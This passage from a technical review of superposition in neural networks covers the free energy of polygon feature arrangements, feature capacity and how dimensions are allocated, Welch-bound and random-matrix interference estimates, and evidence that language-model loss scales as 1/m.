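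The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this second advantage. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the polygon's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means a larger volume. If the loss rises quadratically in d independent directions and is flat in the others, λ is d/2. A model with six features in two dimensions has 18 parameters: 12 weights and 6 biases. For a hexagon, only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss rises in the other 17 directions and λ = 8.5. For a pentagon with one feature dropped, that feature's two weights and bias can also vary without changing the loss, as long as its bias stays negative and its vector short. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.

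The square is harder to classify because its neighbouring vectors are at exactly 90 degrees. They repel only when the angle between them shrinks, so the curvature depends on the direction of the change. For four features, Chen and colleagues obtained values of λ from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach.

The posterior prefers the polygon with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

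N L + λ log N + c.

Here L is the polygon's average loss in their data and c is a constant, which they estimated from the prior. With few samples, the λ log N term favours the pentagon. As N grows, the hexagon's lower loss outweighs this term. The difference in loss is 0.0206, and the hexagon's constant is higher by 2.75 because its longer vectors and larger biases are less likely under the prior. With these values, the formula predicts a switch at N ≈ 600. Without the constants, the predicted switch would be at about 445, so its exact position depends on the constants, which are the least certain part of the formula.

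To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew Monte Carlo samples from the posterior, using ten datasets for each number of training samples N, and classified each posterior sample by the number of corners its vectors formed. The majority shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between N = 600 and N = 700. The classification became unreliable below about N = 400, and at N = 4,000 most chains stayed where they had started. For five features, they found a similar switch from the square to the pentagon. For four features, the square has zero loss and dominated at every N.

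Chen and colleagues trained the model with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples, starting close to a square. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known critical points and dropped suddenly from one to the next. Each drop came with a rise in the estimated λ, as in the Bayesian case. But they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon, even though the hexagon dominates the posterior at 1,000 samples. The posterior covers all arrangements at once, so one can dominate it even if gradient descent doesn't find a path there.

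They therefore proposed only a one-way connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: any transition during training has a counterpart in the posterior as N grows. Most of the observed transitions fit, but the evidence for two was inconclusive because the predicted switch came at very small N, where the free-energy formula is unreliable. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, used the same toy model to test whether free energy also predicts the rate of transitions, much as an energy barrier sets the rate of a chemical reaction. The paper's experiments on several kinds of network recovered some known scaling laws but departed from the theory elsewhere. *Math for AI safety* still lists the link between this theory and gradient descent as a central open question.

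### When the expansion fails

The expansion requires the expected number of active features, E = np, to be small, not just p. At E = 0.1, about 5% of non-empty inputs have more than one active feature, compared with 42% at E = 1. With 10,000 features and p = 0.005, as in the example with 50 active features, the probability that exactly one feature is active is about 10^(−20).

Even the five-feature comparison soon reaches this limit. With zero biases and s fixed at 0.84, the loss up to order p² is 0.267p + 0.955p² for the pentagon and 0.333p + 0.667p² for the square with one feature dropped. The two losses cross at p ≈ 0.23 because the pentagon has the smaller first term and the larger second one. At that point E is already 1.1, and about 8% of inputs have three or more active features, which this calculation leaves out. The calculation therefore shows that the square becomes better as p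 rises, but it can't locate the boundary precisely.

Perpendicular groups are an exception, because features in different groups never interfere. The loss of m opposed pairs of unit vectors at zero bias is exactly mp²/3 for any m. Only the expected number of active features within a group has to be small. Elhage and colleagues noted that trained networks often form such small groups, so the one-feature term matters more than one would expect from the total number of active features.

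When many features overlap and E is large, each readout receives many small contributions at once, so the Gaussian approximations of Cowsik and colleagues and Guo and colleagues apply.

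## How should limited dimensions be divided among unequal features?

Comparing arrangements one by one works for a handful of features, but there are too many arrangements to compare when there are many features of unequal importance. Scherlis and colleagues instead work out what fraction of a dimension each feature should get, then check that feature vectors with those fractions exist.

### Feature capacity

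The capacity of feature i is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and overlap of either sign lowers the value. A feature without a vector has capacity 0 by convention. Rotating W or multiplying it by a constant leaves every capacity unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues had already defined the "dimensionality" of a feature as |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)², where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to unit length. This equals C_i, as multiplying the numerator and denominator by |w_i|² shows. In their networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Each fraction is the number of dimensions a group occupies divided by its number of features. A triangular bipyramid combines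 a triangle and an opposed pair, so three of its features have dimensionality 2/3 and two have 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity C_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and its readout w_i · h, taken before the bias and the ReLU. Each feature in an opposed pair has a capacity of 1/2, which is the linear ceiling from the two-feature model.

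Capacity therefore doesn't measure how well a nonlinear network recovers a feature. The features in an opposed pair have capacity 1/2 at every p, yet the ReLU readout recovers them almost perfectly when they are rare. Two features with identical vectors also have capacity 1/2 each, but no readout can determine which one is active. As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity describes the geometry of the feature vectors and doesn't specify a decoder, its accuracy or whether the network uses the feature.

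### Why capacities add up to at most m

The bound follows from comparing the readout w_i · h with the best possible linear readout. Suppose the features have variance 1 and W has rank m. The covariance matrix of the hidden vector is then F = WW^T, and its covariance with x_i is w_i. By the standard regression formula, the best linear readout of x_i explains a share

ℓ_i = w_i^T F⁻¹ w_i

of its variance. This share is the leverage score of feature i. The readout w_i · h can't do better than the best one, so C_i ≤ ℓ_i. The leverage scores have a fixed total:

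Σ_i ℓ_i = trace(W^T F⁻¹ W) = trace(F⁻¹ F) = m.

So the capacities add up to at most m. If W has rank below m, the same argument with a pseudo-inverse shows that they add up to at most that rank. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound through the same comparison, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead of regression. Scherlis and colleagues had earlier given a longer proof.

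A network can waste capacity. For example, two unit vectors at 60 degrees to each other in a plane interfere, even though the plane has room for them to be orthogonal. Each has capacity 0.8, for a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2.

Scherlis and colleagues also considered defining capacity as the leverage score. These scores sum to m for any full-rank W, so they don't reflect this kind of waste. The leverage score is more useful in some settings, though, and Guo and colleagues use it when features differ in how often they are active.

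### The allocation rule

Let L(C_1, …, C_n) be the lowest loss that weights with capacities C_1, …, C_n can reach. The remaining problem is to choose the capacities that minimise L, subject to 0 ≤ C_i ≤ 1 and Σ C_i ≤ m. This is like dividing a fixed budget among projects that each have a spending cap.

Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss and that suitable weights exist for every list of capacities that satisfies the constraints. The best allocation then uses the whole budget. The marginal benefit of feature i, −∂L/∂C_i, is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gains capacity. If two features with fractional capacities had different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity from the lower to the higher would reduce the loss. At the optimum, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature with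 capacity 0 has a marginal benefit of at most λ, since otherwise moving some capacity to it would reduce the loss. A feature with capacity 1 has a marginal benefit of at least λ, but it cannot take any more capacity.

Equal marginal benefits are necessary for sharing but not sufficient. When each feature's benefit depends only on its own capacity, sharing also requires diminishing returns, so that moving capacity between features away from the balance point raises the loss. If returns are increasing, moving capacity in either direction lowers the loss. No two features then share, and because m is a whole number, every capacity is 0 or 1.

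None of this depends on the exact definition of capacity. But predicting which features share dimensions requires the function L, and nobody has a general formula for L in the ReLU autoencoder.

### A quadratic model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues therefore changed the model. Their network squares its m hidden numbers, adds up the squares and adds a bias, so it has a single output, |Wx|² + b. The target is also a single number,

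y = Σ v_i x_i²,

where v_i is the importance of feature i. The task is to compute a function of the features, not to reconstruct them. With n neurons the network could match the target exactly, by giving each feature its own neuron and a vector of squared length v_i. With fewer neurons it can't.

The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so their strengths take both signs. Their kurtosis, k = E[x_i⁴], measures how much of the variance comes from rare large values. Write s_i for |w_i|², which the original paper calls n_i. The error consists of terms (s_i − v_i) x_i² and cross terms 2(w_i · w_j) x_i x_j, one for each pair of features. The variance of x_i² is k − 1 and that of x_i x_j is 1. All these terms are uncorrelated, and the best bias removes their mean, so the expected loss is

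L = (k − 1) Σ_i (s_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The definition of capacity gives Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)² = s_i² (1/C_i − 1). Substituting this into the loss splits it into one term per feature:

L = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(s_i − v_i)² + 2 s_i² (1/C_i − 1) ].

Interference now affects the loss only through the capacities. The derivative of the loss with respect to C_i is −2 s_i²/C_i², which does not depend on any other feature.

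For a given capacity, the best squared length is

s_i = (k − 1) v_i C_i / (2 + (k − 3) C_i),

which makes the marginal benefit

2 [ (k − 1) v_i / (2 + (k − 3) C_i) ]².

The allocation rule requires the expression in square brackets to have the same value, θ, for all features that share. Solving for C_i gives

C_i = [ (k − 1) v_i/θ − 2 ] / (k − 3) for k > 3,

with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. The requirement that the capacities add up to m fixes θ. A feature shares if its importance lies between 2θ/(k − 1) and θ. It is absent below that range and has a full dimension above it. Two features can therefore both have fractional capacity only if their importances differ by less than a factor of (k − 1)/2.

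### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

As feature i's capacity C_i rises from 0 to 1, the marginal benefit goes from (k − 1)² v_i²/2 to 2v_i². These values are equal at k = 3. When k is above 3, the marginal benefit falls as a feature gains capacity, so it helps to share dimensions among features. When k is below 3, the marginal benefit rises, so the best network gives a full dimension to each of the m most important features and drops the rest.

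Half a dimension gives (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the benefit of a whole one, which is 80% at k = 9, exactly half at k = 3 and 29% at k = 1.8. Two equally important features should therefore split a dimension at k = 9, but at k = 1.8 it is better to keep one and drop the other.

The number 3 is the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution. At k = 3, the loss is twice the sum of squared differences between the entries of W^T W and those of a diagonal matrix holding the importances. Errors on and off the diagonal then carry the same weight, so the task becomes the standard problem of finding the best rank-m approximation to the diagonal matrix. The solution keeps the m largest importances, as in the linear baseline. Higher kurtosis puts more weight on the diagonal, where the network represents real features, and relatively less on overlaps between features.

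Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its strength when active has mean 0 and kurtosis K, then E[x²] and E[x⁴] are both proportional to p, so

k = E[x⁴]/E[x²]² = K/p.

For strengths spread uniformly on both sides of zero, K is 9/5, so k = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6 and reaches 9 at p = 0.2. If active features are always +1 or −1, K is 1 and sharing starts only below p = 1/3. Because sparsity matters in this model only through the kurtosis, a feature that is always active can also exceed the threshold if its distribution has heavy enough tails. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a kurtosis of 6.

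The threshold doesn't carry over to the ReLU autoencoder, where dropping one of two equally important features is never best. Shi and colleagues likewise warn against treating the kurtosis result as a general criterion for superposition.

### Six features in three dimensions

Suppose that n = 6, m = 3 and k = 9, and that one feature has importance V while the other five have importance 1. If all six share, the condition that their capacities add up to 3 gives θ = 8(5 + V)/30, and the capacity of the odd feature is

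C_1 = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3.

This reaches 0 at V = 10/28 ≈ 0.36 and 1 at V = 40/22 ≈ 1.82. The other five features share three dimensions when V is below the first value and two when it is above the second.

| V | Capacity of the odd feature | Capacity of each other feature | Squared length of the odd feature's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
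| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |

At V = 1, sharing gives a loss of 9.6, compared with 24 for keeping three features and dropping three.

For other values of k, the odd feature shares when V lies between

2(n − 1) / [(k − 3)m + 2(n − 1)] and (k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)].

At k = 3 both limits equal 1, so the feature goes straight from nothing to a full dimension. As k grows, the lower limit falls towards zero in proportion to 1/k, but the upper limit never exceeds (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. A feature more than 2.5 times as important as the rest therefore gets its own dimension, however rare the features are.

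### Comparison with trained networks

Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons across a range of importances and sparsities, and plotted the capacity of the odd feature at each point. The trained diagram has the same shape as the analytic one. At mild sparsity the capacity jumps from 0 to 1, while at higher sparsity it rises smoothly through a region where features share dimensions. They found the same general shape when they replaced the square with a ReLU or GELU in both the network and the target, although the formulas apply only to the quadratic case.

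The jump and the smooth region meet at V = 1 and k = 3, where all marginal benefits are equal and constant, so any allocation that uses the full three dimensions is optimal. Scherlis and colleagues compare this point to the critical point of a physical system, where a line of first-order transitions ends. The capacity jumps by a whole dimension for every k below 3, but the jump in the marginal benefit, from (k − 1)²/2 to 2, shrinks to zero as k approaches 3. They leave open whether the analogy extends further, for instance to critical exponents.

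They also trained ReLU autoencoders on six features, and the results match the quadratic model less closely. The odd feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large part of the diagram, which suggests an opposed pair, whereas in the quadratic model it changes steadily. With three dimensions, the autoencoder also kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with five dimensions it didn't. Part of the difference comes from how importance is defined. Dropping a feature increases the loss in proportion to v_i² in the quadratic model, but in proportion to I_i in the autoencoder.

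When features are sparse, the capacity that the autoencoder gives a feature can also jump. Elhage and colleagues started from five equal features arranged in a pentagon, each active with probability 0.05, and varied how often one of them was active. When that feature became more frequent, the other vectors moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. These shifts fit the idea that capacity follows a feature's effect on the loss. But once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, its vector vanished and the remaining four formed two opposed pairs. The loss curves of the two arrangements cross at that point, so the feature's capacity drops from a clearly positive value to zero. The quadratic model has no such jump above k = 3.

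The loss of the ReLU autoencoder depends on more than lengths and capacities. For example, three features in two dimensions can form a triangle, with capacities of 2/3 each, or an opposed pair plus a third feature with its own dimension, with capacities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both sets of capacities add up to 2, and which arrangement has the lower loss depends on the distribution of strengths, as the small-p expansion showed.

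### Which weight matrices use the full capacity

Scherlis and colleagues call W efficient if its capacities add up to m. The simplest efficient matrices satisfy WW^T = cI for some number c, which means the feature vectors form a tight frame. Then C_i = |w_i|²/c, so features with longer vectors have more capacity. Dividing W by √c gives a semi-orthogonal matrix, whose rows are perpendicular and have length one.

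An efficient matrix can also consist of several blocks of this kind in mutually perpendicular subspaces, each with its own c. Scherlis and colleagues proved that every efficient matrix has this block-semi-orthogonal form, up to rotating the hidden space and reordering the features. Features interfere only within a block, and the capacities in a block add up to its number of dimensions. If a feature's capacity within a block grows to 1, its vector becomes perpendicular to the rest and forms a block of its own.

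They also proved that a semi-orthogonal matrix exists for every list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m. The proof reduces each list to a shorter one. If two capacities add up to at most 1, the proof merges them into one. It then takes a matrix for the shorter list, adds a column of zeros, and rotates it together with the merged column. The rows stay perpendicular with length one, and the rotation angle determines how the merged capacity splits between the two columns. If no two capacities add up to 1 or less, the proof replaces every C_i by 1 − C_i and m by n − m, which gives a list that contains such a pair. A solution for the new list also yields one for the old list, because the rows that extend its matrix to an n-by-n orthogonal matrix have the required column lengths.

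Three features can have capacities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 in two dimensions. The complements, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, add up to 1, so they are the squared entries of a unit row (√0.2, √0.3, √0.5). Two orthonormal rows perpendicular to this one form a matrix whose three columns have the desired capacities. The columns are at angles of about 109, 120 and 131 degrees to each other.

The calculation above minimised the quadratic model's loss over capacities and lengths without checking that matching vectors exist. The existence result shows that they do. At the optimum, features that share dimensions have s_i = θC_i, which is the relation inside a single block, and fully represented features get perpendicular vectors of squared length v_i. The solution is therefore an exact minimum over all W.

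Different arrangements of the features often reach the same minimum loss. For example, six equal features in three dimensions have the same loss whether they form three opposed pairs or lie along the six diagonals of an icosahedron, because the quadratic model penalises positive and negative overlaps equally. Scherlis and colleagues found that all features with fractional capacity in their trained quadratic networks belonged to one large block, whereas ReLU autoencoders tend to form many small blocks. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small blocks suit the autoencoder because it can set the vector lengths in each block separately, even though the capacities in each block must then add up to a whole number.

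### Capacity and eigenvalues

Ivanov and colleagues rewrite capacity in terms of the eigenvalues of F = WW^T, which doesn't depend on how the features are numbered. Since Σ_j (w_i · w_j)² = w_i^T F w_i,

C_i = |w_i|²/κ_i, where κ_i = w_i^T F w_i/|w_i|².

The number κ_i is the average of the eigenvalues of F, weighted by the share of w_i's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. Capacity equals the leverage score exactly when w_i lies in a single eigenspace. Total capacity therefore reaches the rank of W only if every non-zero feature vector is an eigenvector of F. Vectors with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame, which gives the block structure again.

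This result identifies the blocks but not always the shape inside them. For example, a cube and a square antiprism of the right height both give each of eight features a capacity of 3/8 in three dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues use symmetry to tell such shapes apart.

To test whether training reaches the bound, they trained the ReLU autoencoder 3,200 times with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and p from 1 down to 0.01. The total capacity was close to m throughout. It fell slightly short at high sparsity, where some feature vectors were spread over several eigenspaces.

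Nearly reaching the bound is weaker evidence for exact blocks than reaching it. The relative shortfall of feature i is σ_i = 1 − C_i/ℓ_i. Ivanov and colleagues show that, at full rank, the total shortfall m − Σ C_i equals Σ ℓ_i σ_i. If the total capacity is within 1% of m, features with a relative shortfall of 10% or more can hold at most a tenth of the dimensions. They also prove that if w_i involves only eigenvalues between a and b, then σ_i is at most ((b − a)/(b + a))². So if all the eigenvalues are within 10% of a central value, the total capacity is at most 1% below m, even if every vector is spread across all of them.

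Random vectors can also come close to the maximum total capacity. For n random unit vectors in m dimensions, the sum of squared overlaps in the denominator of C_i averages 1 + (n − 1)/m, so the total capacity is about n/(n + m − 1) of the maximum. With 1,024 features, this is 98.6% at m = 16 but only 67% at m = 512. Random directions would therefore produce near-saturation in the narrowest networks, so only near-saturation in the wider ones indicates that training organised the vectors.

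## How large is the interference among many overlapping features?

When thousands of features overlap, the interference in each readout is the sum of many small contributions, and a short calculation gives its typical size.

### The variance of one readout

Suppose every feature vector has length one. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j.

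The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, η_i.

Let the feature vectors point in independent random directions. To find the typical overlap, choose coordinates so that w_i lies along the first axis. Its overlap with w_j is then the first coordinate of w_j. The squares of the m coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the mean squared overlap is 1/m. Overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, and for a given w_i the overlaps with different vectors are independent. The cross terms in η_i² therefore average to zero, which leaves a variance of

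S/m, where S = Σ_{j≠i} x_j².

If k other features are active and their mean squared strength is q, this is about kq/m. Averaged over inputs, it is about Eq/m.

In the earlier example of 10,000 features with E = 50, uniform strengths give q = 1/3. With 1,000 dimensions, the interference has variance 50/3,000 ≈ 0.017 and standard deviation 0.13. The average active feature has strength 0.5, so it stands out clearly from the interference. With 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.41, almost as large as the average feature's strength. Halving the standard deviation requires four times as many dimensions.

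For fixed weights, η_i also has a non-zero average over inputs because strengths are never negative. This offset is small here, about 0.008 at 1,000 dimensions, and the bias can cancel it.

### The Welch bound

Random directions aren't the best possible. The Gram matrix W^T W limits how much better any other arrangement can be. With unit vectors its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are non-zero, because W has only m rows. The sum of the squares of m numbers with a fixed total is smallest when they are equal, so

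Σ λ_i² ≥ m (n/m)² = n²/m.

The left side also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of the matrix. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives the mean-square Welch bound:

mean of (w_i · w_j)² over i ≠ j ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

Equality holds only when all m eigenvalues are n/m, which means WW^T = (n/m)I, so the features form a tight frame. Such frames exist for every n ≥ m, because Scherlis and colleagues' existence result covers the case where every feature has capacity m/n.

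The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average, so

max |w_i · w_j| ≥ √[(n − m)/(m(n − 1))].

The thesis *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) notes that both results are called the "Welch bound". The maximum version is harder to attain because all overlaps must also have the same absolute value, which makes the vectors an equiangular tight frame. For real vectors, this is possible only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2. Three vectors at 120 degrees attain both bounds. A regular pentagon attains the mean bound, with a mean squared overlap of 0.375, but not the maximum bound, because its largest absolute overlap is 0.81 rather than 0.61.

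Compared with random vectors, a tight frame reduces the mean squared overlap by a factor of (n − m)/(n − 1). At n = 2m this is about one half. When n is much larger than m, there is almost nothing to gain, as these values for m = 100 show:

| Features | Mean squared overlap, random | Mean squared overlap, tight frame | Non-zero eigenvalues, random | Non-zero eigenvalues, tight frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
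| 200 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.17 to 5.8 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 4.7 to 17.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 81 to 121 | 100 |

The Welch bound limits only the mean-square overlap, regardless of sign. When n = 2m, for example, features arranged in opposite pairs along perpendicular axes attain the bound, even though each feature has an overlap of −1 with its opposite and 0 with every other feature.

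Even with a tight frame, the error depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance and a tight frame of unit vectors, the best linear readout is W^T scaled by m/n. Using W^T without this scaling multiplies the error by n/m, which is a factor of 100 for 10,000 features in 100 dimensions.

### The eigenvalues of a random Gram matrix

The ranges in the table come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices. If n and m grow with n/m fixed, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of random vectors spread over the interval from λ₋ to λ₊, where

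λ± = (√(n/m) ± 1)²,

with density √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)]/(2πλ). Their mean is n/m, as in a tight frame, but their variance is also n/m, whereas a tight frame has no spread at all. This variance accounts for the extra interference. It raises Σ λ_i² by m × n/m = n, which is the difference between the total squared overlap of random vectors and that of a tight frame.

The spread in interference is √(m/n) times the mean, or 71% of the mean at n = 2m and 10% at n = 100m. Some hidden directions carry more features than others, and a feature vector that is closer to a crowded direction picks up more interference. As n/m grows, the crowding evens out without any optimisation.

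On each input, a random subset of the features is active. *Frame Moments and Welch Bound with Erasures* (Haikin, 2018) extends the mean-square bound to the Gram matrix of such a subset, and to the third and fourth moments of its eigenvalues. Equiangular tight frames attain all of these bounds and are the only frames that attain the fourth-moment bound.

### When the interference is close to Gaussian

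How often interference gets through the ReLU depends on the whole distribution of η_i, not just its variance. Theorists usually assume this distribution is Gaussian.

For fixed weights and random inputs, η_i is a sum of n − 1 independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian if no single term contributes a noticeable share of the variance. Lyapunov's condition is a convenient test. It requires the sum of the terms' third absolute central moments, divided by the total variance to the power 3/2, to go to zero. For rare features with uniform strengths and overlaps of equal size, this ratio is about 1.3/√E, so the number of active features has to be large even if the total number of features is already large.

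Structured weights can violate the condition at any size. In an opposed pair, all of a feature's interference comes from its partner, so η_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise equals the negative of the partner's strength. Lyapunov's ratio is then about 1.3/√p, however many pairs there are. The triangles and pentagons that form in small groups have the same problem. Correlated features violate the assumption of independence. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so that each strengthens the other's readout.

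With random directions, the interference across the inactive features for a single input is close to Gaussian with variance S/m when m is large, even if only one feature is active. But S changes from input to input, so the distribution over all inputs is a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, and its kurtosis exceeds 3 by three times the relative variance of S. For uniform strengths this excess is 5.4/E, which is 0.11 at E = 50 and 5.4 at E = 1.

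An excess of 0.11 matters little near the centre of the distribution but more in the tails. *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb that about 30 independent terms are enough for a Gaussian to describe typical fluctuations, but notes that large deviations depart from it significantly. At E = 50, interference above two standard deviations is about 2% more common than a Gaussian predicts, interference above three is 27% more common, and interference above four is about twice as common.

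The ReLU makes the far tail important. Suppose the bias is −4 standard deviations, so that only interference above 4 standard deviations gets through. With 10,000 features, a Gaussian predicts 0.3 false activations per input, and the mixture gives nearly 0.7. Training penalizes large positive overlaps, so in trained networks the Gaussian can instead predict too many false activations, as it does for the networks of Guo and colleagues.

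A bound avoids the approximation. Vompa calculated every moment of the overlap between two random unit vectors. The fourth is 3/(m(m + 2)), slightly below the value 3/m² for a Gaussian with the same variance, and no even moment is larger than its Gaussian counterpart. It follows that, for a given input,

P(|η_i| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−m t²/(2S)).

With m = 1,000, S = 50/3 and t = 0.5, the bound is 0.0011, about ten times the Gaussian estimate of 0.00011.

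Vompa also tested a Gaussian estimate of the probability that at least one readout is off by more than a given tolerance. The tests used 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 features in total and 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination. As failures became rarer, the measured rates approached the estimate, down to the lowest rate the tests could measure reliably, about 0.25%. However, each combination had a fixed number of active features, all of strength 1, so the tests didn't include the variation in S between inputs that thickens the tail in the toy model.

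### An exact law for Gaussian feature vectors

The joint distribution of all the readouts is known exactly for one kind of random matrix. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, give every feature vector independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/m, so its squared length is 1 on average. Exactly k features are active, each with strength 1, so h is the sum of their vectors.

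Let H = |h|²/k, which has the distribution of a chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom divided by m. Let σ = √(kH/m), and let the Z's be independent standard Gaussian variables, one per feature. Then the readouts have the same joint distribution as

- H + σ(Z_i − Z̄) for the active features, where Z̄ is the average of Z over the k active features;
- σZ_j for the inactive features.

The proof holds h fixed. The vectors of inactive features are independent of h, so their inner products with it are independent Gaussians with variance |h|²/m = σ². Each active vector equals h/k plus a Gaussian deviation independent of h. The h/k part contributes |h|²/k = H to the readout. The k active vectors sum to h, so their deviations sum to zero, which is why Z̄ appears.

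Given the length of h, the interference on inactive features is therefore exactly Gaussian for any k, including k = 1, whether or not the strengths are equal. The inactive readouts depend on each other only through the common factor σ. With k = 50 and m = 1,000, σ is about 0.22 and varies by only about 2%.

An inactive readout has mean 0 and variance k/m. An active readout has mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/m, and any two active readouts have covariance 1/m. The variance of an active readout would be (k − 1)/m with unit vectors, and the additional 2/m comes from the random length of the feature's own vector.

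Because the law removes the need to construct W, it also makes very large systems easy to simulate. Li and colleagues sampled systems with 1024⁴ features, about 10¹², to test dimension thresholds for logic gates. Their result for non-Gaussian entries is weaker. If the entries are independent with sufficiently light tails, and k and m/k are both large, one tail probability for a readout that adds two features has the same leading exponent as in the Gaussian case. Whether similar laws hold for learned weights remains open.

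### From interference to a 1/m loss

Liu and colleagues used the 1/m size of squared overlaps to explain why larger language models have lower loss. They trained the standard toy model on features with unequal frequencies, usually with E = 1, and used weight decay to control superposition. Positive decay shrinks the feature vectors, so the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions. They call this weak superposition. Negative decay pushes every vector towards length one, so the network represents all the features. They call this strong superposition.

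Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network doesn't represent. If it represents the r most frequent features perfectly, the loss is q Σ_{i>r} p_i. When the feature frequency p_i is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, and r is about m, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). Other frequency distributions don't produce a power law.

Under strong superposition, every feature is represented and the loss comes from overlaps. An active feature j with strength v contributes (w_i · w_j)v to the readout of feature i, and the square of this contribution is about v²/m.

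The ReLU and the bias complicate this argument. With 10,240 random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions and no bias, one active feature would add about 5v² to the loss, because the ReLU removes only the negative half of the interference. Dropping the feature would add only v², so the network needs negative biases. A bias of −c/√m lowers the readout of an active feature by c/√m, which adds c²/m to the squared error. The overlaps are also of order 1/√m, so for fixed n and c the leakage is proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that the bias doesn't change the exponent, but they didn't solve for the best weights and biases. Guo and colleagues found the 1/m decay only above the width at which every feature has a vector.

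The experiments used 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Under strong superposition, the loss fell as m to the power −1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially decreasing frequencies, −1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and −0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly decreasing frequencies. The fits for the last two exclude the two smallest widths. In networks with 1,000 features, the exponent also stayed near −1 as E rose from 1 to about 7.5.

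The more frequent features had vectors longer than one, and the mean squared overlaps of these vectors were close to the Welch bound. This is weak evidence of a special arrangement, because for 5,000 vectors in 100 dimensions the bound is only 2% below the value for random vectors. The spread of the absolute overlaps is better evidence. It was mostly much smaller than for random vectors, as it would be if the vectors were close to an equiangular frame.

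The loss decays faster with m when feature frequencies fall steeply. Liu and colleagues summarise their measurements with an exponent of max(1, 2(α − 1)), which rises above 1 when α exceeds 1.5. Their explanation starts from the limit on equiangular frames, which allows only about m²/2 features to have uniformly small overlaps. The total frequency of the remaining features falls as m^(−2(α−1)). But if the loss were simply the sum of a 1/m part and this part, the slower-decaying part would dominate at large m, and the exponent would be the minimum of the two, not the maximum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is an observation and that they can't predict the transition.

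A different superposition model gives a different exponent. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the final loss fell as m to the power −1.30 ± 0.01 for widths m from 32 to 512. The paper calls this consistent with roughly inverse scaling, but the exponent differs from −1 by far more than the fitting error.

### The evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues then examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and took its vector from the corresponding row of the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. These models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. No token's vector had a length near zero, so by their definition the models are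 in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap of the normalised vectors fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, not squared error. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues consider a hidden state that points exactly along the correct token's vector, and expand the loss for small overlaps. The first-order term contains the sum of the overlaps, which they take to depend on the language, not the width m. The second-order term contains the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m if the vectors' lengths don't depend on m. The measured lengths fit that assumption.

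They evaluated the models on four text datasets and fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant,

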